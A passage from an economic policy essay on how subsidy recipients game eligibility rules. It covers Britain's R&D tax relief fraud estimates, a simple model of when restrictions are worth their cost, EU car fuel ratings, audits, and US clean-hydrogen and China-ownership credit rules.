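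Surveys that Pasachoff cites found that recipients spent more time on compliance than on improving their work. Some designed programmes around the paperwork at the expense of the grant's purpose, treating the restriction as the criterion they had to meet. Governments with weak administration lost out, rather than new companies competing with old ones, and these cases do not show that anyone wrote the rules to exclude those governments.

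### Britain's tax relief for research

Britain's tax relief for company research is a better test of these restrictions than most, because Britain has used almost every kind and its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), investigates random samples of claims. To qualify, a company must spend money on a project that seeks an advance in science or technology. Until 2024, most small and medium-sized companies claimed under one scheme and large companies under another. A small loss-making company could collect up to £33.35 in cash for every £100 it spent on research. According to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024*, the annual cost of the reliefs rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23.

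HMRC first put error and fraud in research tax relief for 2020–21 at £336 million, but later raised the figure to £1.1 billion, according to MoneyAge's *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*. Its first random enquiries found something wrong in about half of all claims, but signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth. Many of the other faulty claims may have been honest mistakes or relabelling that a company believed was allowed. According to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, HMRC found slightly more non-compliance in claims supported by specialist research advisers. Almost a third of sampled claims involved no qualifying research.

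The government added its restrictions over about three years:

- From 2021 it limited the cash a loss-making small company could receive to three times its payroll taxes, with an exception for claims below £20,000 that PwC's *United Kingdom* describes. A shell company with no staff could no longer make a large claim.
- For accounting periods starting from April 2023, companies that were new to the relief, or had not claimed recently, had to notify HMRC within six months of the end of the period.
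- From August 2023 every claimant had to submit an additional information form describing its projects and naming any adviser.
- From April 2024 companies could no longer have the money paid directly to a third party such as an adviser. The government also merged the two main schemes, leaving a separate one for loss-making small companies that spend heavily on research.

HMRC also opened many more enquiries. *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25* (Challinor, 2025) states that its compliance staff for the relief grew from 100 to more than 500. *HMRC gets tougher on R&D claims*, from East Midlands Business Link, reports that the tax under investigation in one directorate doubled to £641 million in 2023–24. From April 2023 the government also cut the maximum payment to a typical loss-making small company from £33.35 to £18.60 per £100 of research, and raised the credit that large companies used from 13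 to 20 percent.

The estimates below come from HMRC's annual accounts (2026) and, for the first two years, from press reports of earlier accounts, including Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025).

| Financial year | Error and fraud | Share of all relief | Share in the small-company scheme or its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.1 billion | 16.7% | 24.4% |
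| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% | over 25% |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2024–25 (projected) | £442 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | £475 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |

In 2024 HMRC estimated the loss since 2020 at £4.1 billion, a figure that the BBC's *Error and fraud in business tax schemes cost £4.1bn* made well known. HMRC's later estimates for the same four years total about £3.7 billion.

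The fall is large, but it is weak evidence that the information form worked. Most of it came in the 2022–23 estimate, which only partly reflected the administrative changes, according to HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025). In the next estimate, every sampled claim came with a form. The rate in the small-company scheme was 3.6 percentage points lower, but HMRC says the difference is not statistically significant. Of the 350 claims sampled, investigators had closed 334 and found 109 of those at least partly wrong.

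The overall error rate fell partly because changes to the relief rates shifted money towards the scheme that large companies used, where errors had always been rarer. If the error rate in each scheme had stayed at its 2022–23 level, the overall rate would still have dropped from 9.9 to about 7.9 percent the next year. The figures for the last two years provide no new evidence of how claimants behave, because HMRC produced them by applying the 2023–24 results to later spending. HMRC will probably not report measured results for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts.

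### Who stopped claiming

Companies made 87,180 claims for accounting periods ending in 2020–21 and 46,950 for those ending in 2023–24, according to Leyton's *An examination of 2025's R&D Tax Credit Statistics*. In September, Ingham (2026) reported in *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* that the latest official figures showed 40,325 claims for 2024–25. HMRC called this a 17 percent fall, so it must have revised the previous year's count up to about 48,600. HMRC believes the form was a key reason for the fall. Leyton, which advises claimants, also blames the notification rule.

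The restrictions seem to have removed many claims that should never have been made, which gives some support to Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument. In 2023–24 the number of claims fell by 26 percent, but the research spending behind them fell by only 1 percent. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, claims fell by more than 70 percent in hotels and restaurants, retail, property and education, where scientific advances are presumably uncommon. They fell least in sectors such as manufacturing and information technology.

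They also removed small claims in general. HMRC found a larger drop among claims for up to £15,000 of relief than among those above £250,000, as expected when the form and the risk of enquiry cost about the same for a claim of any size. Challinor, whose firm advises claimants, says that companies withdrew many valid claims. If HMRC records a valid claim withdrawn to avoid a dispute as a corrected error, its figures overstate the amount of error.

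The evidence for the incumbency argument is mixed. Large companies' qualifying spending rose by 14 percent in 2024–25, twice the overall rate, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *UK business R&D spending climbs to £51bn as companies increase investment*. This implies spending by smaller companies was flat or slightly down, though HMRC warns that its figures for them are not comparable with earlier years. Companies claiming more than £2 million accounted for most of the growth in the average claim. The notification rule favours incumbents most directly, because companies that claim regularly are exempt from it.

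But the government had also made relief more generous for large companies and less generous for small ones, which would have shifted money towards large companies even without any paperwork. The number of first-time claimants fell by 41 percent in 2022–23, but it had been falling since 2019–20, well before the form was introduced. Large companies' claims fell by 12 percent in 2023–24, then rose by 4 percent the next year. None of these figures is evidence about whether large companies influenced the rules.

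The ban on paying third parties shows how controls can multiply, because it is easy to satisfy. The share of claims naming another payee fell from 16 to 2 percent in a year, according to HM Treasury's *FST Letter for Lord Agnew*. But an adviser can still take the same fee by invoicing the client, so the fall does not mean that bad advice became less common. The information form seems harder to get around, since the share of claims with something wrong fell from about half in the first random sample to a third. An adviser can still write a plausible description of a project that never happened, though. In 2026 HMRC told auditors that it planned no further changes but was reviewing whether it had gone far enough. The auditors are considering accepting a higher error rate, because getting it below 1 percent might cost more than it was worth.

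These figures cannot separate the effects of the form, the notification rule, the enquiries and the new rates, because all four came within about two years and left no comparable group of companies unaffected. The main rate of corporation tax also rose from 19 to 25 percent in April 2023, which changed the value of both reliefs. The same problem affects a finding reported in July in *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026). Some of those companies may have cut their research because of the enquiries, but the relief had also shrunk by almost half for many of them.

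A more serious gap is that random enquiries cover only submitted claims, so HMRC cannot use them to tell whether the tens of thousands of claims that disappeared were mostly false or mostly honest. The case for the restrictions depends heavily on the answer. HMRC could find out more by returning to its first random sample, which predates the form, and checking which of those companies stopped claiming. The restrictions sorted claimants well if companies with wrong claims were much more likely to stop than those with correct ones, but they mainly discouraged companies from applying if both groups stopped at similar rates.

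In May 2026 HMRC began a voluntary trial in which small companies can get assurance about a claim before they make it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. The trial gives honest companies some certainty, but companies with no real project have little reason to volunteer. The October 2026 Budget brought a consultation on simplifying business taxes, including the research reliefs, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *Tax* (2026).

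## When a restriction is worth its cost

HMRC can estimate how much research relief it loses to error and fraud, but not how much real research its controls discouraged. A restriction can reduce both false claims and real research, so a drop in false claims is not enough to justify it. A small illustrative model, not fitted to any real scheme, shows how to weigh these two effects.

### Real and false units

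Suppose that a government pays a firm *s* dollars for each unit of research it reports. The firm does *r* real units at a total cost of *r*²/(2*a*) and reports *g* false ones at a total cost of *g*²/(2*b*). Each extra unit of either kind costs more than the last. A large *a* means that the firm can expand real work cheaply, and a large *b* means that it can game cheaply. It adds units of each kind until the next one would cost more than *s*, so

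*r* = *as* and *g* = *bs*.

Each real unit is worth *v* dollars to society, and a false one is worth nothing. The payment is a transfer, but raising a dollar in tax costs the economy *m* dollars on top of the dollar itself, for example because people work less. The net benefit of the subsidy is then

*W* = *vr* − *r*²/(2*a*) − *g*²/(2*b*) − *ms*(*r* + *g*).

Substituting *as* and *bs* for *r* and *g* gives an expression in *s* alone, and the rate that makes it largest is

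*s* = *va* / ((*a* + *b*)(1 + 2*m*)).

At that rate, *W* is proportional to *a*²/(*a* + *b*). A restriction changes *a* and *b* but not *v* or *m*, so if the government can reset the rate, a restriction is worth adding only if it raises *a*²/(*a* + *b*).

Let *a* be 3, *b* be 1 and *v* be 10, and let the government pay 10 dollars a unit. The firm does 30 real units and reports 10 false ones. The government spends 400 dollars, or 13.33 per real unit. Now suppose a new rule requires the firm to document every project. The rule halves *b* to 0.5, but the paperwork also cuts *a* to 2.4. The firm does 24 real units and reports 5 false ones, and the government spends 290 dollars, or 12.08 per real unit.

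The rule has lowered *a*²/(*a* + *b*) from 2.25 to 1.99, so it is not worth having. An official would probably still call it a success, because the false share has dropped from 25 to 17 percent and each real unit costs less. The rule is worth having only if *a* stays above about 2.67, which means it can discourage at most 11 percent of the real work the firm would do at a given rate.

The table adds an assumption that *m* is 0.25, so that raising a dollar costs the economy 25 cents.

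| Scheme | Rate | Real units | False units | Outlay | Outlay per real unit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 10, no restriction | 10.00 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 400 | 13.33 | 0 |
| Rate of 10, restriction | 10.00 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 290 | 12.08 | 22.5 |
| Best rate, no restriction | 5.00 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 6.67 | 75.0 |
| Best rate, restriction | 5.52 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 88 | 6.67 | 66.2 |

If the rate is fixed at 10, the restriction helps whenever *m*, the cost of raising a dollar, is more than about 0.045. Economists usually put that cost well above five cents. But a rate of 10 is too high here, and the restriction is a clumsy way to spend less. Halving the rate does far more good, and adding the restriction after that makes things worse.

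The outlay per real unit is the same in the last two rows. At the best rate it always equals *v*/(1 + 2*m*), whatever *a* and *b* are, so officials who set the rate well could not use this figure to tell a good restriction from a bad one.

In the model, even a restriction that ended gaming completely would be worthwhile only if the share of real work it discouraged was no more than the share of reported units that had been false. If a quarter of units are false, that limit is a quarter of the real work, and if 1 percent are false, it is 1 percent. Further restrictions therefore become harder to justify as gaming falls, which supports the British auditors' doubts about trying to get errors in the research relief below 1 percent.

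### What the model leaves out

The restriction in the example makes each unit more expensive, but many real ones impose a fixed cost on every claimant. A firm earns *s*²(*a* + *b*)/2 from claiming, which is 50 dollars at a rate of 5 when *a* is 3 and *b* is 1. A firm a tenth as large, with *a* of 0.3 and *b* of 0.1, earns 5 dollars. If a form costs 6 dollars to complete, the small firm stops claiming, and society loses the net benefit of its research, which was 7.50 dollars. A sham company with *a* of 0 and *b* of 1 still claims, because it earns 12.50 dollars. The form therefore deters the small firm but not the sham company, the reverse of the sorting that Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped for.

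The model also assumes that the firm would do no research without the subsidy. If the firm would have done *B* units anyway, the government pays for those too, and *va* in the formula for the best rate becomes *va* − *mB*. With *B* at 20 and *m* at 0.25, the best rate drops from 5 dollars to 4.17. This is another reason to pay less, but a lower rate doesn't help the government tell real units from false ones.

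Gaming does not always grow smoothly with the payment. A slightly lower credit would not have stopped the black liquor claims, but excluding the fuel did. Claimants also adapt. *b* may recover once advisers learn to write convincing project descriptions, so a government that judges a restriction by its first year may overrate it.

In the model, false units waste money but do no other harm. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, list other harms. Faking penalises people who find it harder to fake, makes the measure less informative, and can turn the public against a scheme. After German hospitals manipulated waiting lists for liver transplants, organ donations fell by 20 to 40 percent. There is also evidence that dishonesty spreads from person to person.

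In the example, the restriction becomes worth adding if each false unit does more than about 4.40 dollars of this kind of harm, even with the rate set correctly. The case for a restriction is therefore stronger for a scheme like the HFC-23 credits, where gaming raised emissions, than for one where gaming only wastes money.

### Car buyers who gained from false ratings

Gaming can also benefit people who had no part in it. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sold, based on a laboratory test of fuel consumption. The EU backed the limit with fines, but several countries also began to tax or subsidise cars according to the same ratings.

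In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) compared cars' fuel ratings with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Cars released before 2007 used somewhat more fuel on the road than in the test, and this gap was fairly stable, but for 2014 models it averaged more than 50 percent. About 65 percent of the improvement in ratings since the policy began was false. Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules let them send in a car without its side mirrors or optional equipment, tape over its seams and over-inflate its tyres.

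Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market under a rule that each firm must lower its average rating by 5 percent. If firms comply honestly, by changing prices to sell more of their efficient models, the median price rises by €1,860. If they game the whole 5 percent instead, buyers are €215 per household better off than under honest compliance, even when buyers fully believe the ratings. They lose €17 by choosing cars that burn more fuel than they expect, but gain €232 from lower prices. Without any policy, the same gaming costs buyers €24 per household, since carmakers can charge more for a car that seems efficient.

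These figures leave out the climate, which was the reason for the policy. Gaming raised the average fuel consumption of the simulated cars by about 6 percent compared with honest compliance, and more people bought cars. Reynaert and Sallee accept that gaming a well-designed policy cannot make society better off. The gain also depends on honest compliance being expensive. When they let firms comply with technology that cost less than the fuel it saved, gaming left buyers worse off by €375 per household. Some of the gain may just reflect a poor policy, because Reynaert found in a separate evaluation that the actual standard missed its emissions target and did not improve welfare.

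The result implies that a government has to check ratings itself if it wants them to be honest, because it cannot rely on customers or competition to deter gaming. Customers often punish a dishonest firm by buying elsewhere, but *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee 2016), an earlier version of the study, argues that they have less reason to when the dishonesty keeps prices down. In the later simulations, a carmaker that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed the rule lost 16 percent of its profit.

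### Lower rates and unmeasured work

Lowering the subsidy rate requires no extra forms or inspectors. In the model, a quarter of claims are false whatever the rate, but a lower rate helps by eliminating the most expensive units, both genuine and false. Where a false claim has a minimum cost, a lower rate can end the abuse altogether, as when Northern Ireland cut its payment for extra heat below the price of the wood pellets burned to produce it.

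*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a stronger argument for weak incentives. In its model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a school can test students' basic skills but can't measure whether a teacher encourages curiosity. A bonus for test scores draws the teacher's time away from other work. If the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This can be true even when the measure is perfectly accurate.

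In the illustrative model, reporting false units doesn't reduce real research, so the best rate is never zero. But the engineers who write up old projects to look like research may be the ones who could do new research. If so, a higher rate could leave them less time for new research, and the best rate would be lower than the formula gives. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom give the basic idea of the model, that an employer should weigh the resources people waste on manipulation against the real work that incentives produce.

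The case for a fixed wage depends on the recipient wanting to do the work. A university laboratory with a fixed grant will probably do research, but a company with no interest in the goal may take the money and do nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain that an employer can get more of a task by paying for it or by limiting what else the worker may do, and that limits are most useful where performance is hard to measure. A firm can let salespeople on commission run personal errands during the day, because the commission gives them a reason to get back to selling. It has more reason to forbid errands for a clerk on a fixed salary. The Irish herring rules worked in a similar way, by keeping crews at sea, where they could do little but fish.

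A restriction may be the best option left when a government cannot lower the subsidy rate, which is often the case in practice. Governments promise fixed payments for years so that firms will invest, and Northern Ireland's boiler owners had borrowed against such a promise. Legislators may also find it easier to vote for a crackdown on fraud than for a cut to every claimant's payments.

### Random audits with penalties

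An audit costs an honest firm something only if an inspector picks it, while a form costs every firm something. Suppose that each false unit has a probability *p* of detection, and that a firm caught with one must repay the money and also pay a penalty of *k* times that amount. Gaming stops being profitable when

*p*(1 + *k*) ≥ 1.

The penalty has to be nine times the payment if the chance of detection is one in ten, and 99 times if it is one in a hundred. Smaller penalties still help. At a rate of 5 dollars in the example, a penalty equal to the payment and a one-in-ten chance of detection would reduce the false units from 5 to 4 without affecting the 15 real ones.

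Penalties of nine times the payment would be hard to justify when honest mistakes are common, as they may be in Britain's research relief. A government can reserve heavy penalties for deliberate false statements, but it then has to prove intent, which lowers *p*. Penalties also don't deter gaming through accurate claims, like those for black liquor.

The best evidence that audits change later behaviour comes from income tax. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing Americans in the top tenth by income brings in more than 12 dollars, compared with 5 dollars for those below the median. Using audits that the IRS had assigned at random, they found that audited taxpayers went on to pay at least three times as much in extra tax as the audit itself had recovered.

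Audits may affect subsidies differently from taxes. An audited taxpayer still has to file a return, but an audited company can stop claiming the subsidy, even for real research. The treasury would have more money in both cases, so a government that counted only revenue would mistake the lost research for a success.

Audits can also distort behaviour if inspectors check procedures and not results. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied public purchasing in Chile, where officials could hold an auction or award a contract directly. Auctions involve more steps, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on them as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. Audited agencies then held fewer auctions, and fewer suppliers competed for their contracts. Audits of a research credit could similarly discourage detailed records if each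 extra page gave inspectors something else to find fault with. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on whether the research took place.

Audits work best when there are few claimants to cover, which is the main argument for a notch like InnoCom's.

### Payment on later outcomes

A government can also wait and pay for the result it wants. Europe could have taxed fuel instead of regulating ratings. Drivers would then have paid tax on the fuel they burned, and taping up a test car would not have saved them anything. Reynaert and Sallee found that buyers lose from false ratings under a fuel tax, so buyers would have had a reason to avoid carmakers that cheated.

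For subsidies, the main drawback is the wait. Suppose the firm in the example, which would get the best rate of 5 dollars a unit, is paid five years later, when officials can identify the real units. If the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the government must promise 8.05 dollars a unit to give it the same incentive. If the government discounts at 3 percent, that promise costs it 6.95 dollars a unit in today's money. Paying for 15 real units this way costs 104 dollars, compared with 100 dollars for paying at once for 15 real units and 5 false ones. On these assumptions, waiting costs the government about as much as tolerating the gaming. Waiting would compare better if more of the claims were false or the delay were shorter. A new company that cannot borrow might not survive the wait, however high the subsidy rate.

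Outcomes also depend on luck. A firm may do excellent research and find nothing, and it will want extra pay for bearing that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this extra pay rises with the square of the incentive, so doubling the payment for an uncertain result quadruples it. A government can limit the risk by paying partly for effort and partly for results, as the 1819 Irish bounty did by paying for both tonnage and fish.

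Tying a subsidy to a later outcome does not make it harder to game than tying it to an earlier one if recipients can produce the later outcome when nobody needs it, as businesses in Northern Ireland could with heat. A fuel tax works because drivers have no reason to burn fuel they do not need.

### Undisclosed criteria

If a government keeps its criteria secret, firms can't aim at them, but they also can't plan for them. If a company thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that real research will qualify, the subsidy is worth a fifth less to it, and in the model it does a fifth less real work. Secrecy also makes it hard for rejected applicants to challenge a decision, because they don't know what it was based on.

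Secret criteria also leak. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed the answers to a statewide test to pupils. An adviser who files hundreds of claims a year will soon work out what gets through, but a small company that files one will not, so secrecy could help the firms that officials most want to stop.

It is usually better to publish the criterion and keep the details of the check secret. The European test used a fixed series of speeds and accelerations, so a carmaker could tune an engine to do well on that series. Officials could instead have announced that they would measure fuel per kilometre, then picked a car from a showroom and chosen the route on the day. Carmakers would still have known what to aim for, and even one willing to cheat would have had to make the car efficient on any route.

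### Awards that do not reward faking

Some subsidies are fixed awards, such as grants or certificates, for applicants with high enough scores. The obvious rule is a cutoff, which creates a notch where the award jumps from nothing to the full amount. Suppose the award is worth $100, faking each point costs $10, and firms with a true score of 60 or more deserve the award. If the cutoff is 60, any firm with a true score between 50 and 60 gains by faking the points it lacks.

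Perez-Richet and Skreta replace the cutoff with a probability of winning that rises with the score. Nobody has a reason to fake if raising a score never adds more to the expected award than it costs to fake the increase. In the example, this means the chance of winning can rise by at most 10 percentage points for each point of score. If scores are spread evenly and deservingness rises steadily with them, the best such rule gives a firm no chance at 55, an even chance at 60 and a certain award at 65. A firm at 58 has a 30 percent chance and gains nothing by faking a score of 65, which would add 70 dollars to its expected award and cost 70 dollars.

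The drawback is that some awards go to the wrong firms. A firm with a score of 62 deserves the award but has a 30 percent chance of missing it, and a firm with 58 may win one it does not deserve. The error is smaller when faking costs a lot to set up but little for each extra point, because the probability of winning can then rise more steeply around 60.

The method fails if small exaggerations cost almost nothing. Any increase in the probability of an award would then reward someone for exaggerating slightly, so the government must give the award to everyone or to no one. False units in the illustrative model have this kind of cost, and the first few hours of padding on a timesheet probably do too.

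A government that cares only about who wins should tolerate some faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, found that the most accurate test sets a standard stricter than the real one, which deserving applicants exaggerate to meet. It also approves some undeserving applicants at random, so that they have less reason to fake. This test leaves deserving applicants worse off. In two simulated examples from the 2026 paper, at the settings most favourable to honesty, ruling out faking reduced the value of the awards to the government by 6.25 and 4.4 percent and raised applicants' welfare by 144 and 209 percent. Ruling out faking is better when the government gives enough weight to applicants' costs or to the wider harm from faking, when faking is expensive, and when scores are only a weak guide to merit.

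The theory covers identical awards, not credits that pay for each unit. Officials would also need to know roughly what faking costs, and they would have to explain to a firm that scored 62 why one that scored 58 had won. If the award is money, they could avoid the lottery by paying 70 percent of the full amount to the firm that scored 62 and 30 percent to the firm that scored 58. A firm that cares only about its expected payment would have no more reason to fake than under the lottery, though officials would have to check more winners.

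## Restrictions on clean-energy and electric-vehicle subsidies

Restrictions on a subsidy are easiest to justify when false claims do harm beyond wasting money. The American tax credit for clean hydrogen is a strong candidate for restrictions because hydrogen falsely claimed to be clean can cause more emissions than ordinary hydrogen.

### Hydrogen from grid electricity

Oil refineries and fertiliser plants use large amounts of hydrogen, which most producers make from natural gas. That process releases about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilogram of hydrogen, according to *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States* (Ricks, Xu and Jenkins, 2022). An electrolyser splits water with electricity and emits no carbon itself, but it needs about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. If a gas-fired power station supplies that electricity, each kilogram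 of hydrogen causes about 20 kilograms of emissions.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave producers a tax credit for each kilogram of clean hydrogen they make in a plant's first ten years. The IRS's *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025) sets out the rates, which rise with inflation.

| Emissions per kilogram of hydrogen | Credit per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4 kg | $0.60 |
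| 1.5 to 2.5 kg | $0.75 |
| 0.45 to 1.5 kg | $1.00 |
| Under 0.45 kg | $3.00 |

Producers get these rates only if they pay construction workers the prevailing wage and take on apprentices. Otherwise they get a fifth as much, a difference of up to $2.40 per kilogram of hydrogen. The credit also drops sharply once emissions reach 0.45 kilograms per kilogram of hydrogen. A plant that otherwise ran on clean power would lose $2 per kilogram of hydrogen if slightly more than 2 percent of its electricity came from gas.

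Nobody can trace power through the grid from a particular wind farm to a particular customer. A hydrogen producer that wants to claim clean power therefore buys certificates, each of which represents a unit of electricity from a clean source. If it buys them from a wind farm that has supplied nearby homes for ten years, a gas or coal station has to run more, because the homes still need electricity and the hydrogen plant has added to demand. Total emissions rise, even though the producer can claim that it made its hydrogen with wind power.

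The credit makes it worthwhile to run electrolysers at almost any hour. If a kilogram of hydrogen takes 50 kilowatt-hours to make, the $3 credit covers electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour before the producer sells any hydrogen. In Ricks and colleagues' model, electrolysers with the credit ran nearly all year, including when coal and gas stations met the extra demand. Without the credit, and with hydrogen selling for $1 a kilogram, they ran only when cheap renewable or nuclear power was available and caused very little pollution, so the subsidy itself created most of the harm, as it did with the HFC-23 credits.

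### New, local and hourly

Regulators considered requiring that the power behind the certificates be generated by a new source, in the same region as the hydrogen plant, and in the same hour the plant uses it.

Ricks and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating the western American grid in 2030. They added a one-gigawatt electrolyser to each of six zones in turn and compared total emissions with and without it. With no conditions, each kilogram of hydrogen added more than 10 kilograms of emissions in every zone, and nearly 40 in Wyoming and Colorado. Making the hydrogen from natural gas would have emitted less.

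Matching the plant's annual consumption with new clean power hardly helped. Producers bought the cheapest renewable power in bulk and kept their plants running when it was scarce. Other subsidies had already made so much wind and solar worth building that certificates cost almost nothing, and buying them added almost no construction.

Hourly matching gave the lowest emissions in every zone, and in some zones they were close to zero. In others, the hydrogen plant took the best wind sites, and coal stations stayed open because the remaining sites were more expensive. The other two conditions also mattered. When plants could use existing clean power, hourly matching had no effect on emissions. When a plant in one test bought solar power from another zone, it used local fossil-fuel power whenever the lines between the zones were full.

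Hourly matching raised the cost of hydrogen by up to $1 per kilogram, and by almost nothing where geothermal power was available. A kilogram of truly clean hydrogen saves about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide when it replaces ordinary hydrogen, so a credit of $3 per kilogram pays about $300 for each tonne saved. If producing the hydrogen causes 20 kilograms of emissions, the government pays the same $3 for a net increase of about 10 kilograms.

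Zeyen and colleagues, who modelled Germany and the Netherlands, had instead found that annual matching could work well. Giovanniello, Cybulsky and colleagues (2023), in *Clean electricity procurement for electrolytic hydrogen*, traced the disagreement to an assumption about additionality. In Ricks and colleagues' model, hydrogen producers competed with everyone else for new wind and solar farms, so a farm built for hydrogen could replace one that would have supplied homes. Zeyen and colleagues first modelled everything that would have been built for other customers, then added farms for hydrogen.

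Giovanniello and colleagues modeled both versions for Texas and Florida. Under annual matching, emissions were near zero when the wind and solar farms built for hydrogen were all additional. When those farms competed with other wind and solar farms, hydrogen from plants running around the clock caused more emissions than hydrogen from natural gas. But if the law also required wind and solar to meet 60 percent of other demand, competition raised emissions much less, and emissions from flexible plants were below the threshold for the top credit.

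They recommended starting with annual matching, moving to hourly matching later, and dropping the hourly requirement once the grid was very clean. Their results partly supported producers' complaints about cost. With hourly matching and a constantly running electrolyser, hydrogen generally still cost more than $1 a kilogram after the credit, too much to compete with hydrogen from natural gas. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews this literature and nevertheless finds that hourly matching is the most consistent way to avoid extra emissions.

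All these results, including the extra emissions under weak rules and the cost of strict ones, are predictions from simulations. Measuring either effect would require knowing what the grid would have looked like without the hydrogen plants.

### The final rules

The Treasury adopted all three conditions in January 2025. A power source counts as new if it began commercial operation no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant entered service. It must be in the same region as the plant, although RSM's *Final regulations issued for the clean hydrogen production credit* notes some flexibility for power imported from other regions. Producers can match their consumption over a calendar year until the end of 2029, but must match it hour by hour from 2030, even at plants already running. A plant that opens at the start of 2028 will have two years of annual matching and eight of hourly matching.

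The Treasury first proposed to start hourly matching in 2028 but delayed it to 2030, mainly because few certificate registries could track power by the hour. In a survey of nine registries, two already did so with limited software, four expected to be ready in under two years, one needed three to five years, and two gave no estimate.

Some producers can also use existing power where the Treasury thought doing so was unlikely to raise emissions. California and Washington qualify because state law caps emissions there. A nuclear reactor at risk of closing can supply up to 200 megawatts if it meets a financial test for two of the years from 2017 to 2021. This test is hard to game because owners can't make a reactor look less profitable in past years. A reactor that restarts after being shut down for at least a year counts as new, unless the owner closed it to qualify.

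The Treasury rejected a simpler proposal to treat 5 percent of all existing clean generation as new. Supporters argued that some clean power is wasted when supply exceeds demand. But this happens at particular times and places, and most of the power the proposal covered would have had other users.

The 36-month limit is easy to check but does not establish additionality, because a wind farm that a developer would have built anyway also qualifies. Ricks and colleagues thought a stricter test would be difficult or impossible to enforce, since officials would need to know what developers would have done otherwise. But they recommended excluding power sources that state law already required, because hourly matching failed in their model without that exclusion. The Treasury counts these sources as new, saying it is hard to determine what the law requires. The rules may therefore allow more emissions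 than in the model's best results.

Europe has similar rules, which were due for review in 2026. *Mitigating business risks from renewable PPA power sourcing uncertainties* (2026) examines the risk that a producer required to use new supply will be unable to deliver the hydrogen it has promised if the new wind or solar power is unavailable.

The 2025 tax law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act did not change the credit's rates but shortened the time to qualify. According to EY (2025), a plant must begin construction before 1 January 2028; the original deadline was 2033. The credit was still available on these terms in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *E2 Law Podcast Episode 25* (2026).

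Congress's forecasters now expect few claims for the hydrogen subsidy. They cut its projected cost from $7.2 billion for 2024–28 to $400 million for 2025–29 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). At the top rate, $400 million would subsidize about 133,000 tonnes of hydrogen over five years, compared with the roughly 10 million tonnes the United States makes each year.

The new forecast is poor evidence for producers' warnings that the conditions would hold the industry back. The first forecast dates from late 2024, after the Treasury had proposed a stricter version of the rules. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that the new deadline explains the drop, since plants that start in time can collect the credit into the early 2040s. A more likely reason is that hydrogen remains expensive. Argus, which tracks about 140 planned American projects, says that for many of them even a credit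 of $3 a kilogram will not bring costs down to what buyers will pay.

### Chinese owners and Chinese parts

The 2025 law also denies the main federal credits for clean power, batteries and energy equipment to projects with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. China matters most because it dominates the production of solar panels and batteries. The restriction serves a purpose other than cutting emissions, since a Chinese panel cuts them as much as any other. It needs further rules to prevent gaming, because a company can rearrange its ownership or purchases without ending its dependence on China.

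The first test concerns ownership. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Focus on Clean Energy Tax Provisions* explains that the law bars the four governments, their citizens, companies formed or based in those countries, and any company more than half owned by these parties, wherever it is registered. The law also bars a company as under their influence if one barred owner holds at least 25 percent of it, several together hold at least 40 percent, barred lenders provided at least 15 percent of its debt, or a barred party can appoint its directors or senior executives.

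Each of these limits is a notch, so owners have a reason to stay just below it. In late 2025 Canadian Solar announced that it would move its American business into joint ventures in which its Chinese subsidiary would hold 24.9 percent. This is legal, and it reduces the Chinese company's share of the profits. But a company that sells part of its stake can also keep control through a contract, for example by licensing its technology on terms that let it decide how the factory runs. The law therefore disqualifies companies that make payments under contracts giving a barred party "effective control".

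T1 Energy, a Texas solar manufacturer that bought its panel factory from the Chinese company Trina Solar in 2024, is a hard case to judge. *Texas Solar Company Seeks Valuable US Green Energy Tax Credits* (Catenacci, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that T1 was trying to stay eligible while keeping business ties to a large Chinese solar company, and that experts thought these ties could disqualify it. T1 has complied with the ownership test if the ties are ordinary purchases, but if they give the Chinese company control, the change of ownership was a form of re-routing, much like the finance company's ownership of a leased car.

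### The input-cost ratio

The second test concerns equipment. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, describes the "material assistance cost ratio", which must reach a minimum that depends on when construction begins. The ratio is

(total direct cost of the equipment − cost of equipment from barred companies) / total direct cost of the equipment.

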